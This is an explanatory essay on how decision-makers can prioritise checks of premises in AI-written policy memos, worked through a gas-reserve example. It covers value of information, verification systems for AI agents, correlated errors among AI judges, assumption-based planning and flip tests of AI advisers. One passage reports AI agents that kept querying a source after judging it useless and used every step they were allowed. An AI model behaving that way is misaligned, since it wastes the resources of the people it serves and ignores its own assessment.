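The government can decide whether to run the second check after seeing the result of the first. If it learns after eight days that the supplier is friendly, it should drop the purchase and skip the two-day check on the filling. That happens half the time, so checking the supplier first takes 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 9 days on average. Checking the filling first takes 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2 days.

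*Sequential testing problem* (2025), a research review, gives a rule for options that are right only if several independent conditions all hold. We should divide the time needed to test each condition by its chance of failing, and start with the lowest result. The cut-off gives 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 and the filling gives 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20, so the cut-off comes first. If an engineer could settle the filling in one day, its result would drop to 10 and it would come first instead.

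The rule minimises only the average effort, so the government must still have ten analyst-days available in case it needs both checks. The rule also doesn't account for elapsed time. Two analysts working at the same time would finish in eight days, and when delay lowers the chance of filling the reserve, an earlier answer may be worth two wasted days of someone's work.

If the checks are made in sequence, the government can also use earlier results to decide which check is worth making next. In the eight-day plan from greedy selection, the price matters only if the reserve can be full and the loss avoided turns out to be the smaller figure. If the government stops whenever the remaining checks can't change its choice, the plan takes about seven days on average, with no loss of value.

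### When to stop

Checking should stop when no remaining check, alone or combined with others, could improve the decision by more than it costs. Evaluating each check only on its own is easier but can lead to stopping too early, as it would with the two intelligence services that are useful only together.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives a condition for when an AI agent should stop checking a remembered fact before acting on it. Suppose the fact has a 10% chance of being false, a check is right 90% of the time, and holding back means a loss of 1. If the check confirms the fact, the chance that it is false drops to 1.2%. If the check contradicts it, the chance rises to 50%. An agent that would lose less than 2 by acting on a false memory should act regardless of the result, and one that would lose more than 82 should hold back regardless. The check is useful only when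 the potential loss is between 2 and 82, and that range shrinks once we include the loss from checking itself.

A weak check is worth running only up to a certain level of stakes, because passing it can't provide enough reassurance to justify a very dangerous action. People tend to overlook this limit and assume that higher stakes always justify another check. A perfect check has no such limit, so when the stakes are high, it may be better to skip the weak check and spend the budget on a better one.

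It can be unfair to blame a team for missing the one check that would have prevented a bad decision, as Bui and Mai (2026) show in *Who Should Verify?*. They consider a team that wants to learn which of its review procedures is best by buying correct answers to test questions. Sometimes one answer would be enough, but the team doesn't know which one. In some of these cases, a team using any reliable search method must buy an average of at least (*n* + 1)/2 answers, where *n* is the number of unresolved questions. With 39 questions, that is 20 purchases instead of one.

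AI agents that do the checking may not stop when they should. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents kept querying a source even after judging its results useless. Telling them their step limit mainly led them to use every step. When researchers doubled the limit from 8 actions to 16, agents answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made about twice as many calls to a failing source, but they didn't succeed more often. Most of these experiments used small models, so the exact behaviour may not carry over to stronger ones, but a program that enforces the stopping rule is a simple safeguard. Human staff with a fixed deadline might also need an enforced stopping rule.

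### Choosing checks that can change the answer

*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies value of information to the output of AI models. A model generates 16 answers to a question about a medical image. The program then breaks the answers into claims, such as which part of the body the image shows, and uses a limited budget to check some of them, rather than choosing an answer by the usual majority vote.

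For each possible check, the program estimates how much the leading answer's score would rise on average after the result, and divides this by the cost of the check. It makes the check with the highest ratio, updates the scores and repeats until the budget runs out or no check is worth enough. A claim that all the leading answers share is not worth checking, however doubtful, because the result would raise or lower their scores together. Similarly, if a government has already ruled out doing nothing and is choosing between the gas reserve and the factory scheme, learning a fact that raises the value of both by the same amount won't help it choose.

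Verifying individual claims can take far fewer checks than verifying whole answers. Zhang and colleagues give an idealised example with six yes-or-no claims and 64 answers, one for each combination. Checking each claim once identifies the correct answer in six checks, while checking whole answers one at a time takes 60 checks to have more than a 95% chance of finding it.

The gains on real questions were much smaller. Here they are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

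| Test | Questions | Gain over majority vote | Gain over random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | 2,334 | 0.26 (−0.47 to 0.99) | 1.11 (0.43 to 1.80) |
| PathVQA | 9,903 | 0.43 (0.05 to 0.81) | 0.29 (−0.09 to 0.68) |
| PMC-VQA | 10,000 | 0.58 (0.19 to 0.97) | 0.22 (−0.18 to 0.61) |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 0.40 (−0.15 to 0.95) | 0.35 (−0.20 to 0.90) |

The program was clearly better than checking claims at random only on VQA-Med, where it was not clearly better than making no checks at all. The random method also had fewer kinds of check to choose from, so the comparison slightly favors the program.

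Poor checks explain much of this. On a scale where 0.5 means that a check doesn't separate good answers from bad ones at all, the AI model's judgments of single claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54, so choosing carefully among them achieves little. The right answer was also often missing. On MedXpertQA-MM, none of the 16 answers was correct in 706 of the 1,333 cases where the majority vote was wrong. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that looking one check ahead can miss checks that are useful only in combination.

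A minister's staff might do better, because an engineer's inspection of a cavern should be much more informative than 0.54. But the program could estimate the quality of its checks from thousands of questions, while the staff have only one memo and must guess how good theirs are.

### Alternative routes to a conclusion

When a recommendation has several independent lines of support, confirming one complete line is enough. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, build this rule into a system that supervises AI agents as they check records. In their example, a company accepts a report of a software flaw if it has a description, plus either a severity rating with an expert-reviewed advisory or a link to a published advisory. An agent that finds the expert review missing may err by accepting the report anyway or by giving up without looking for the link.

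PRIME fixes the acceptable combinations of evidence before any checking begins, so nobody can adjust the requirements to suit the results. A separate program records each result and blocks any conclusion not supported by a complete combination. The program also identifies the strongest conclusion that the evidence could still justify within budget, and directs the agent to the combination that would use the least of that budget to reach it. If the agent stops early, the program can run the remaining checks itself.

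Khosravi and Huo tested this on 480 tasks that they built from public records of software flaws, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. An agent that could see the requirements still reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of the tasks, while PRIME reported none. Blocking alone made the agent too cautious, with a score of 30.1 out of 100 for justified conclusions. Adding directions raised the score to 45.5, and having the program finish the checks raised it to 59.2, the highest possible on these tasks.

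These results depend on correct requirements and accurate checks, and the tasks had both. "Does this record contain a severity rating?" has a definite answer, unlike most questions about a foreign government. PRIME can also use a tight budget badly. In one of Khosravi and Huo's examples, it uses all three available checks on the strongest conclusion, which fails, leaving only the weakest. Two checks would have been enough to justify the intermediate conclusion.

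A strategic decision can also have alternative routes. Either the neighbour's 2.2 billion in rent or a hostile supplier would justify buying the gas reserve. When either of two conditions is enough, the review of sequential testing recommends dividing the time or money each test takes by its chance of success and starting with the lowest ratio. If finding out whether the neighbour will sign takes one day and the chance of a yes is 0.5, the ratio is 2, compared with 16 for the cut-off, so the government should ask the neighbour first. A yes would save eight days of work on the supplier.

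### Cheap checks before costly ones

A quick check can help decide whether a thorough one is necessary. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study systems in which a quick check gives each AI answer a score between 0 and 1. They show that if the scores are accurate probabilities, the best policy is to reject answers below a lower threshold, accept those above an upper one, and send the rest to a thorough check.

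The thresholds depend on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the government can get a quick review of the gas supplier that is right 80% of the time, and then a full investigation that is always right but costs 0.3 billion, mostly through delay:

| Quick review | Choice without investigating | Chance of a mistake | Cost of the mistake | Value of investigating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hostile" | Buy | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
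| "Friendly" | Do nothing | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.50 |

The government should buy at once after a "hostile" review and investigate after a "friendly" one, even though the two reviews are equally reliable. It should investigate whenever the chance that the supplier is hostile is between about 0.12 and 0.73.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on Sudoku puzzles, which an AI model filled in one digit at a time. With a resource-intensive check of every digit, the model solved 44.2% of the puzzles and needed 5.32 of these checks per puzzle. With thresholds, it solved 43.1% and needed 2.87, or 46% fewer. With lightweight checks alone, it solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, the scores from lightweight checks were less decisive and the saving was smaller. The method reached 60% accuracy with 2 resource-intensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8.

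The system adjusts its thresholds as results come in, and it randomly sends a few confident cases to the costly check to detect whether the cheap check has started to fail. An office that checks hundreds of AI-written memos a year could probably adjust its thresholds this way, but a government that makes one such decision in ten years can't.

Scores may also be more reliable for some kinds of claim than for others. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, found that a model's uncertainty could be informative for outputs that took few resources to check and almost random for those that took many, or the other way round. Setting a separate threshold for each group raised the share of checks that found an error by up to 17 percentage points on programming tasks, but lowered it by as much as 20 points on mathematics. So if an AI adviser reports 80% confidence in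 its claims about both the price and the supplier's intentions, the two figures may not be equally reliable.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie and Ye, 2026) uses AI screening to save experts from reading bad solutions to difficult problems. Its method left people with an average of 46% fewer bad solutions to review than voting did, under the same low limit on wrongly rejecting good ones. In the mathematical model in *Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026), screening more records can greatly increase what a few careful checks achieve, but the gain is slight if no record scores much higher than the rest.

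### Verification as a scarce resource

AI makes memos easier to write, but people still need time to check them. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models this problem in scientific peer review. Ambitious papers used to be hard to produce, which helped editors tell strong researchers from weak ones. As AI makes these papers easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones, and editors find it harder to direct reviewers to the best work. Reviewers then see less point in reviewing and offer less of their time. The theoretical result is that, past a certain point, making research easier to produce can leave the world with less verified knowledge. Achim also finds that better checking tools or better preliminary screening would help. A minister has a similar problem if every AI-written memo looks equally thorough.

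*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when automation becomes cheap but human checking stays expensive, economic pressure leads people to deploy AI work without verifying it.

The same number of spot checks gives less assurance in a longer document. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how many claims we must check without finding an error to be 80% sure that a document has none. If half of all documents are free of errors and the rest contain two false claims each, we must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. For 90% confidence, we must check 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80. This is a strong reason for a leader to check the claims that the decision depends on instead of trying to certify the whole memo.

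Even a good allocation method may save only a little effort. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a method that learns which AI predictions most need human answers to correct them. The method needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers than an equal division in simulated data, but only 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 tasks. When tasks are similar, dividing the effort equally is reasonable. The four checks in the gas case differ much more, so choosing well among them matters more.

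### Checkers that make the same mistakes

One way to get more from a limited budget is to have several AI systems check the same premise. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. When their mistakes were independent, the two intelligence services that are each right 65% of the time were worth 0.08 billion together. Suppose instead that half the time they rely on the same source and so give the same report. Two "friendly" reports then leave the probability of a cut-off at just over 0.222, marginally above the threshold, so the government would buy anyway and the pair is worth nothing.

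When checkers' errors are correlated, statisticians calculate an effective number of checkers. If the errors of *n* checkers have an average correlation of *r*, the checkers provide about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. This number cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r*, however many checkers we add.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent models, and adding more similar models could not have raised that number above about 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% if their errors had been independent. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the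 panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent voters.

More capable models still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models that judge which of two AI responses is better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Errors were roughly as correlated among frontier models from different companies as among models from one company. An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found more shared errors among accurate models,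 but unlike the 2026 paper, it found more among models from the same developer too.

Mixing strong and weak models gives more independent information, but the weaker models also make more mistakes. Adding five small open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was the most accurate on one of the two tests, but on the second it scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% scored by a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

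Asking the models follow-up questions may not expose a shared error either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if models share a mistake and are consistent about it, there is no contradiction to find.

These results come from short questions with known answers, and nobody can calculate a correlation from a single memo. People also share errors, especially if they read the same reports. Kohli's corresponding figures for human annotators were higher, though, between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. For the gas reserve, a second AI system that reads the same documents about the supplier will probably add little to the first. A diplomat with separate contacts in the supplier's capital could add more, even if they are right less often than either system.

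## What can be done when a premise has no reliable number or cannot be checked?

Even a well-connected diplomat may be unable to learn how the supplier will react to the gas reserve, because the supplier may not have decided yet. Other premises are easy to check, but nobody can say how likely they are to be false, so the value of checking them is hard to calculate. A rough comparison is often enough for these premises.

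### Break-even doubt

Suppose the government will buy the reserve unless it learns that a particular premise is false, and that buying on the false premise would leave it worse off by L than doing nothing. If p is the chance that the premise is false, a reliable check saves p × L on average. A check that costs c is therefore worth making when p is greater than c/L, the break-even doubt. This rearranges the earlier calculation for a perfect check, so that we only need to know whether p is above or below c/L.

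A reserve that isn't full in time wastes 2 billion. If an inspection costs 1 million, the break-even doubt is 1 ÷ 2,000, or 0.05%. An official who has no idea whether the chance of failure is 3% or 20% can still be confident that it is more than 0.05%, so the inspection is worth making. Here are some other premises, with invented costs:

| Premise | Loss from buying if it is false | Cost of a reliable check | Break-even doubt |
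|---|---|---|---|
| The reserve will be full in time | 2 billion | 1 million | 0.05% |
| Pipelines can carry the gas | 2 billion | 20 million | 1% |
| Buying does not provoke the supplier | 0.2 billion | 1 million | 0.5% |
| The reserve is worthless after next winter | None | Any | Never worth checking |

The third row assumes that provoking the supplier would raise the probability of a cut-off from 0.30 to 0.45. It also assumes that somebody offers a reliable check of the supplier's reaction for a million, which is unlikely.

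False alarms can raise the break-even doubt a lot. Suppose the inspector misses 10% of real problems and wrongly condemns 5% of sound caverns. Giving up a reserve that would have filled means forgoing 1 billion, so the break-even doubt for the first row rises from 0.05% to about 2.8%, and the inspector's fee accounts for almost none of that.

Delay also has a cost, but only if the government ends up buying. If delay is a check's only cost, the break-even doubt is therefore c/(c + L). Waiting two months lowers the chance of filling the reserve from 0.9 to 0.8, which costs 0.3 billion. Even if two months of diplomacy were certain to reveal the supplier's reaction, waiting would be worthwhile only if the government thought provocation at least 60% likely (0.3 ÷ 0.5).

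### Preparing for a premise to fail

If a check is impossible or isn't worth the wait, the government can still prepare for the possibility that the premise is false. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a way of doing this while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) tell planners to look for assumptions that are both important and vulnerable. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. Planners can apply both tests without estimating a probability. Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaces "important" with "load-bearing".

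The Army's draft doctrine rested on 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. One stated assumption was that the Army would fight alongside other services, and one unstated assumption was that American long-range weapons would be effective. The researchers also considered the idea that the Army would fight alongside other nations, but this was not important to the doctrine because the Army's operations would stay the same if it fought alone.

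To find events that could make the assumptions fail, the researchers asked 16 officers and analysts to imagine waking up after sleeping for 30 years. They could ask only ten yes-or-no questions about the world to work out what the Army's purpose had become. Their questions showed which changes they thought were possible, without their having to predict any.

For each vulnerable assumption, planners then look for three kinds of response:

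| Response | Purpose | Example for the supplier's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | To warn that the assumption is failing | Gas deliveries fall below the contracted amount |
| Shaping action | To make failure less likely | Announce the purchase jointly with neighbouring countries |
| Hedging action | To limit the damage from failure | Install faster pumps, so that the reserve saves more in a cut-off |

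A signpost should be clear and hard to fake. A gas supplier planning to cut off deliveries has reason to make friendly speeches, so the flow of gas through the pipeline is a better signpost than its ministers' speeches. It also helps to decide in advance how large a fall in deliveries would count as a warning, since each small fall will have an innocent explanation.

The government can wait for a signpost only if it would leave enough time to act. If deliveries would start to fall three months before a cut-off and the reserve takes five months to fill, the warning would come too late, so the government has to decide about the reserve now. If the factories can cut their gas use at two weeks' notice, the government can wait for the warning before paying them.

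Dewar and colleagues give an example from a book by Peter Schwartz, a former head of scenario planning at Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic, and assumed that gas prices would stay high. European countries had informally agreed to limit Soviet supplies to 35% of their oil and gas markets. If relations improved, they might drop the limit, and cheap Soviet gas would push prices down. Shell's planners listed people who might lead a Soviet opening to the West, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and watched whether any of them gained power. As hedges, Shell worked to lower the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. Schwartz is describing a success at a company where he worked, but his account does show that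 the hedges were useful without anyone predicting when, or whether, Soviet policy would change.

We can calculate a break-even doubt for a hedge as well. Suppose the faster pumps cost 0.6 billion and let a full reserve save another 2 billion in a cut-off:

| Supplier's reaction | Net benefit of buying without pumps | With pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Not provoked (cut-off probability 0.30) | 0.70 | 0.64 |
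| Provoked (cut-off probability 0.45) | −0.20 | 0.01 |

The pumps cost the government a net 0.06 billion if the supplier is not provoked and gain it a net 0.21 billion if it is, so they are worth having if the chance of provocation is above 22% (0.06 ÷ 0.27). With the pumps, buying is at least as good as doing nothing in both cases, so the choice between them no longer depends on the premise about the supplier's reaction, even though nobody has learned anything about the supplier.

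### Weak links

A long memo may have dozens of vulnerable premises, too many to prepare for. If the list has to be cut, Dewar and colleagues suggest multiplying each assumption's importance by its probability of failure and dropping those with a low product, but they are wary of doing so. Planners who had done this during the Cold War might have ignored the possibility that the Soviet threat to Europe would disappear.

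Environmental scientists can rank assumptions by how well founded they are instead of how likely they are to fail. The method comes from NUSAP, a system for describing uncertain numbers that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz published in 1990. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Spread is how much a number could vary, and pedigree is where it came from and how strong its basis is. According to *Uncertainty management in complex models*, neither spread nor strength is a sufficient measure by itself.

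Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2005), in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*, adapted this system for the long chains of calculations behind Dutch environmental forecasts. The Dutch environmental assessment agency, PBL, describes the method in seven steps:

1. List the stated and unstated assumptions.
2. Rank them by their influence on the result, using a sensitivity analysis if possible and expert opinion if not.
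3. Score the basis of the most influential ones.
4. Pick out the weak links, which have a strong influence and a weak basis.
5. Examine why each is weak and where the experts disagree.
6. Recalculate the result with other assumptions, or replace the weak ones.
7. Tell readers what the weak links are and how much the result depends on them.

In step 3, a group of experts gives each assumption a score from 0 to 2 on six questions. Is it plausible? Were there many alternatives? Would other analysts have assumed the same? Would the people affected by the decision have assumed the same? Did a shortage of time, data or money force the choice? Could the analyst's own views or interests have influenced it? A low average means the analyst had a lot of room for personal judgment, not that the assumption is probably false.

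Kloprogge and colleagues tested the method on a forecast of deaths and emergency hospital admissions caused by ozone. The experts reduced 24 assumptions to four key ones, all of which were weak links. They included the assumptions that the global background level of ozone would stay constant and that today's worst weather for ozone would still be the worst in future. For a forecast of the length of the growing season, the experts reduced 23 assumptions to seven, of which four were weak links. In both cases, ranking the assumptions by influence ruled out most of them. Pye, Li and colleagues have since used NUSAP in modelling Britain's move to low-carbon energy.

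In the gas case, a binding price would score 2 on all six questions. The premise about the supplier's reaction might average 0.5, so it would be a weak link. Another group could well score it differently, and Kloprogge and colleagues found that their results could depend on who took part. Counting agreement among analysts as a strength is also risky, because the CIA's mistaken assumption about Iraq before the invasion of Kuwait would have scored well on that question.

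### Finding the combinations that fail

Ranking premises one at a time can miss a failure that happens only when several premises are false together. Robust decision making, another method from RAND, looks for such combinations. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend it for deep uncertainty, where the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities or the right model. Analysts run a computer model of a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and use statistics to find what the failures have in common. They change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.

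RAND used this method for a water agency in Southern California, whose 2005 plan had not considered climate change. The researchers tested the plan in 200 possible futures and counted it as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. It failed in 120. Of six uncertain factors, three explained the failures: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. The plan was at risk only if all three happened. Reviewing the plan every five years and correcting any growing shortfall reduced the failures to about 30, and the agency chose a version that made some improvements early and failed in 25.

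The plan would fail only if all three conditions held, so good evidence against any one of them would be reassuring. The agency could start by checking whichever is easiest to investigate.

The same can be done for the gas reserve with a spreadsheet. Let the probability of a cut-off before buying be 0.15, 0.30 or 0.45, the loss avoided 6, 10 or 14 billion, and the chance of filling the reserve 0.8, 0.9 or 1. Buying either leaves the probability of a cut-off unchanged or raises it by 0.15. As before, a cut-off without a full reserve does 15 billion of damage. That makes 54 combinations, and in 28 of them the government would do better not to buy. Each cell of the table covers six combinations and gives the number in which buying is the wrong choice:

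| Probability of a cut-off before buying | Loss avoided 6 billion | 10 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In six of the nine cells, three at the top left and three at the bottom right, neither the supplier's reaction nor the chance of filling the reserve affects the choice. The supplier's reaction changes the best option in only six of the 27 combinations of the other three premises. One of those six is the memo's own set of figures, which is why the premise looked important earlier. The government has some hope of checking the original risk of a cut-off and the loss avoided, so it should probably start with those and then see whether the supplier's reaction still matters.

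### Are invented probabilities better than none?

Many decision analysts think that leaving out probabilities only hides them. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, complains that "deep uncertainty" has become an excuse for not quantifying. Cooke shows that words are a poor substitute for numbers, using a 2010 climate science report that expressed high or very high confidence in six statements. If "high confidence" means a chance of 0.8 for each statement, the chance that all six are true could be anything from 0 to 0.8. An AI memo that expresses high confidence in each of six premises has the same problem.

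Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that people whose choices follow certain rules of consistency act as if they had probabilities in mind, even for questions like whether there is life elsewhere in the universe (Heal and Millner, 2017). We can find such a probability by offering a choice of bets. For example, we can ask an official whether they would rather win a prize if the purchase provokes the supplier, or if a ball drawn from an urn with 30 red balls out of 100 is red. We then change the number of red balls, keeping the total at 100, until the official has no preference. The percentage of red balls at that point is the probability the official gives to the purchase provoking the supplier.

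This argument has some force for the gas reserve. If a provoked supplier would cut off gas with a probability of 45%, buying is the better option as long as the chance of provocation is below 78%. A minister who buys is acting as if that chance is below 78%, even while insisting that nobody can put a number on the supplier's reaction.

Cooke accepts that such probabilities are personal, so two reasonable officials may disagree. They also don't work well for events people can bring about themselves. Cooke would prefer a coin toss to a bet on cleaning the cellar next week if the prize were $10, but not if it were $1 million. The government can't control the supplier, but it can influence the supplier's reaction by how it makes the purchase. It therefore needs separate estimates for buying quietly and for buying with a speech about energy independence.

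Advocates of robust methods worry that people will trust an invented number too much. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Climate change*, objected to a proposal to give future emissions scenarios a single set of best-estimate probabilities. They argued that it could create false certainty and lead to costly corrections later. In the gas case, the figure of 0.45 is itself a guess, and a lot depends on it:

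| Cut-off probability if provoked | Loss from buying if provoked (billions) | Chance of provocation above which doing nothing is better | Value of a perfect check if that chance is 10% (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 78% | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 1.1 | 39% | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 2.9 | 19% | 0.29 |

In the first row, the supplier's reaction is hardly worth investigating, but in the last row, investigating it is worth more than checking whether the reserve will be full, which was worth 0.20 billion. An official who entered 0.45 because the spreadsheet required a number could lead the analysts to check the wrong premise.

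Lempert and colleagues describe an official analysis whose conclusion depended on a single guess. In 2007, Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the likelihood of a very large attack and the amount Congress would pay the uninsured mattered most. Almost any payment above zero would have reversed the two agencies' conclusion.

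This is a good argument against using one number, but not against using probabilities. Assuming no payment means treating that outcome as certain. A decision analyst who gave some weight to every payment from 0 to 100% could have found the same problem. *Deep Uncertainty* notes that many people think subjective probability is enough if analysts also do careful sensitivity and robustness analysis, while others deny that probabilities can be defined at all in such cases.

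Counting failures also requires judgment. Adding a cut-off probability of 0.05 to the gas table creates 18 more combinations, all failures, and raises the share of failures from 52% to 64%. Leaving that row out treats 0.05 as impossible, while giving it as many combinations as the other values may lead readers to treat it as equally likely.

The two sides can make progress without agreeing on how the supplier will react. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what we would have to believe to prefer a different option. Here, we would have to believe that the chance of provocation is above 78%, 39% or 19%, depending on which of the three reactions we expect. If every diplomat the government consults puts the chance below 19%, it should buy, whichever reaction they expect. If some say 10% and others 50%, the choice depends on how severe a reaction they have in mind, so the government should ask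 them about that next. It could also ask its neighbours to join the purchase, which may do more good than another month of refining the estimate.

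## Can an AI adviser be tested by changing what it is told?

If the probability of a cut-off is 0.15 instead of 0.30, the formula in the gas memo no longer favours buying the reserve. The AI system that wrote the memo might still recommend buying it. A flip test checks this by asking the system the same question with one premise changed.

It is easy to confuse this with two other procedures:

| Procedure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
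|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the formula with a different figure | Whether the written argument depends on the premise | Whether the AI system's answer depends on it |
| Flip test | Whether the AI system's answer depends on the premise | Whether it should |
| Ask the AI system what would change its mind | What it predicts about its own answers | Whether the prediction is right |

None of the three reveals whether the probability really is 0.30, which still takes evidence about the supplier.

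### Asking the adviser what would change its mind

An easy first step is to ask an AI adviser what would change its recommendation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests how far we can trust the answer. The researchers gave seven models simple prediction tasks, such as judging from a house's size and number of rooms whether its price was above $1.5 million. Each model then described a changed house for which it would have predicted the opposite. The researchers gave the same model that description in a new conversation to check whether its prediction changed.

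The models nearly always named a change that worked, but it was usually much larger than necessary. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest change the task allowed in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the models mostly named one that was too small. In a similar task about people's incomes, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

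An adviser with the same weakness might say that it would stop recommending the gas reserve if the probability of a cut-off were zero, which is true but useless. Or it might say that it would stop at 0.28, and then still recommend the reserve when told that the probability is 0.28.

Models can also underestimate how much they depend on an input. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), two models that handle images and text predicted how they would answer if one of their inputs were withheld. Under reworded versions of the request, their answers changed more than they had predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons, and less in only 4.

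*Self-Interpretability* (2025) offers evidence on the other side. Researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of things like flats, then asked the models what the weights were. They concluded that models can describe complex processes behind their decisions.

Training also helps models predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two models to do this, and both improved substantially, to about the level of a stronger model that read the same conversations. But a model trained on another model's behaviour predicted it just as well as the other model did after the same training. The researchers found no sign that a model has inside knowledge of itself, although earlier studies disagree on this.

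As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone with access to a model can change what it is told and see how it responds. The adviser's answer is still useful as a list of changes to try.

### A sound flip test

Karvonen and colleagues' experiments are a good example to follow. Google's Gemma 3 had misread a short piece of code, giving a function's output range as 2 to 9 when it was 2 to 11. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the code didn't produce. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 runs with those names and in 1 of 30 when the inputs were called "a" and "b".

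The same approach works for the gas memo:

1. Write down what each change should do to the recommendation. Almost any result is easy to explain afterwards.
2. Put the unchanged question to the adviser 20 times, each time in a new conversation, to see how much its answers vary anyway.
3. Make a control change that should not matter, such as listing the two options in the opposite order, and run the question another 20 times.
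4. Undo the control change, change the premise and run the question 20 more times.

Suppose these are the results:

| Version of the question | Expected effect | Runs that favour buying |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | – | 18 of 20 |
| Options in the opposite order | None | 17 of 20 |
| Probability of a cut-off 0.15 instead of 0.30 | Fewer favour buying | 11 of 20 |

Changing the premise lowered support for buying by 35 percentage points, from 90% to 55%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference varies by chance, is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 20 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 20) = 0.13, or 13 points. The true difference is probably between 10 and 60 points. So the premise almost certainly affects the adviser's answer, but 20 runs of each version give only a rough idea of how much. With 100 runs of each, the standard error would be about 6 points.

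The control matters because any edit might change the adviser's answers. If reversing the options had cut support to 13 of 20, most of the fall to 11 could have come from the adviser's sensitivity to small edits, and the test would have provided little information about the premise.

The repeated runs matter just as much. An adviser that recommends buying in 90% of runs will give different answers to the same question in 18% of pairs of runs. Someone who asked once before changing the premise and once after could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the change.

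An adviser can also respond too weakly to a changed premise. At a probability of 0.15, doing nothing is the better choice under the formula, but the adviser recommended buying in more than half the runs. It may be reasoning badly, or it may be treating the reserve as insurance. We can test this by stating in the question that the government is risk-neutral and running it again. We can also try several probabilities, find where the adviser's answers split evenly, and compare that point with the formula's threshold of 0.22.

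Some practical details can spoil a flip test:

- The question should not include the memo's conclusion, and it needs the new figure everywhere. If it gives the probability as 0.15 but still mentions an expected saving of 2.7 billion, the adviser has to guess which to believe.
- The question should state the new figure as a fact. "We think your figure is too high" tests whether the adviser gives way to criticism.
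- A team that tests 20 premises, and counts any result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, should expect about one false alarm.
- Premises that can stand in for each other, such as the cut-off risk and the neighbour's rent, need a test in which both are false.

### Four tiers of tests

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, developed a standard set of tests for recommendations that nobody can compare with a known right answer. They use "warrant" to mean how wide a range of situations a recommendation has support in. The tests cover choices between two options, and there are four tiers of them:

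| Tier | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing (ten repeats) | Is a laptop or a tablet preferable for college students? |
| 1 | The wording, but not the decision | Is a tablet or a laptop preferable for college students? |
| 2 | The situation becomes narrower | The same question about engineering students |
| 3 | The situation becomes broader or shifts to a related one | The same question about high-school students |

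Tier 1 also includes replacing a word with a close synonym and asking which option is worse, which should reverse the answer. A second AI model writes the new versions, about four per question for tier 1 and eight each for tiers 2 and 3.

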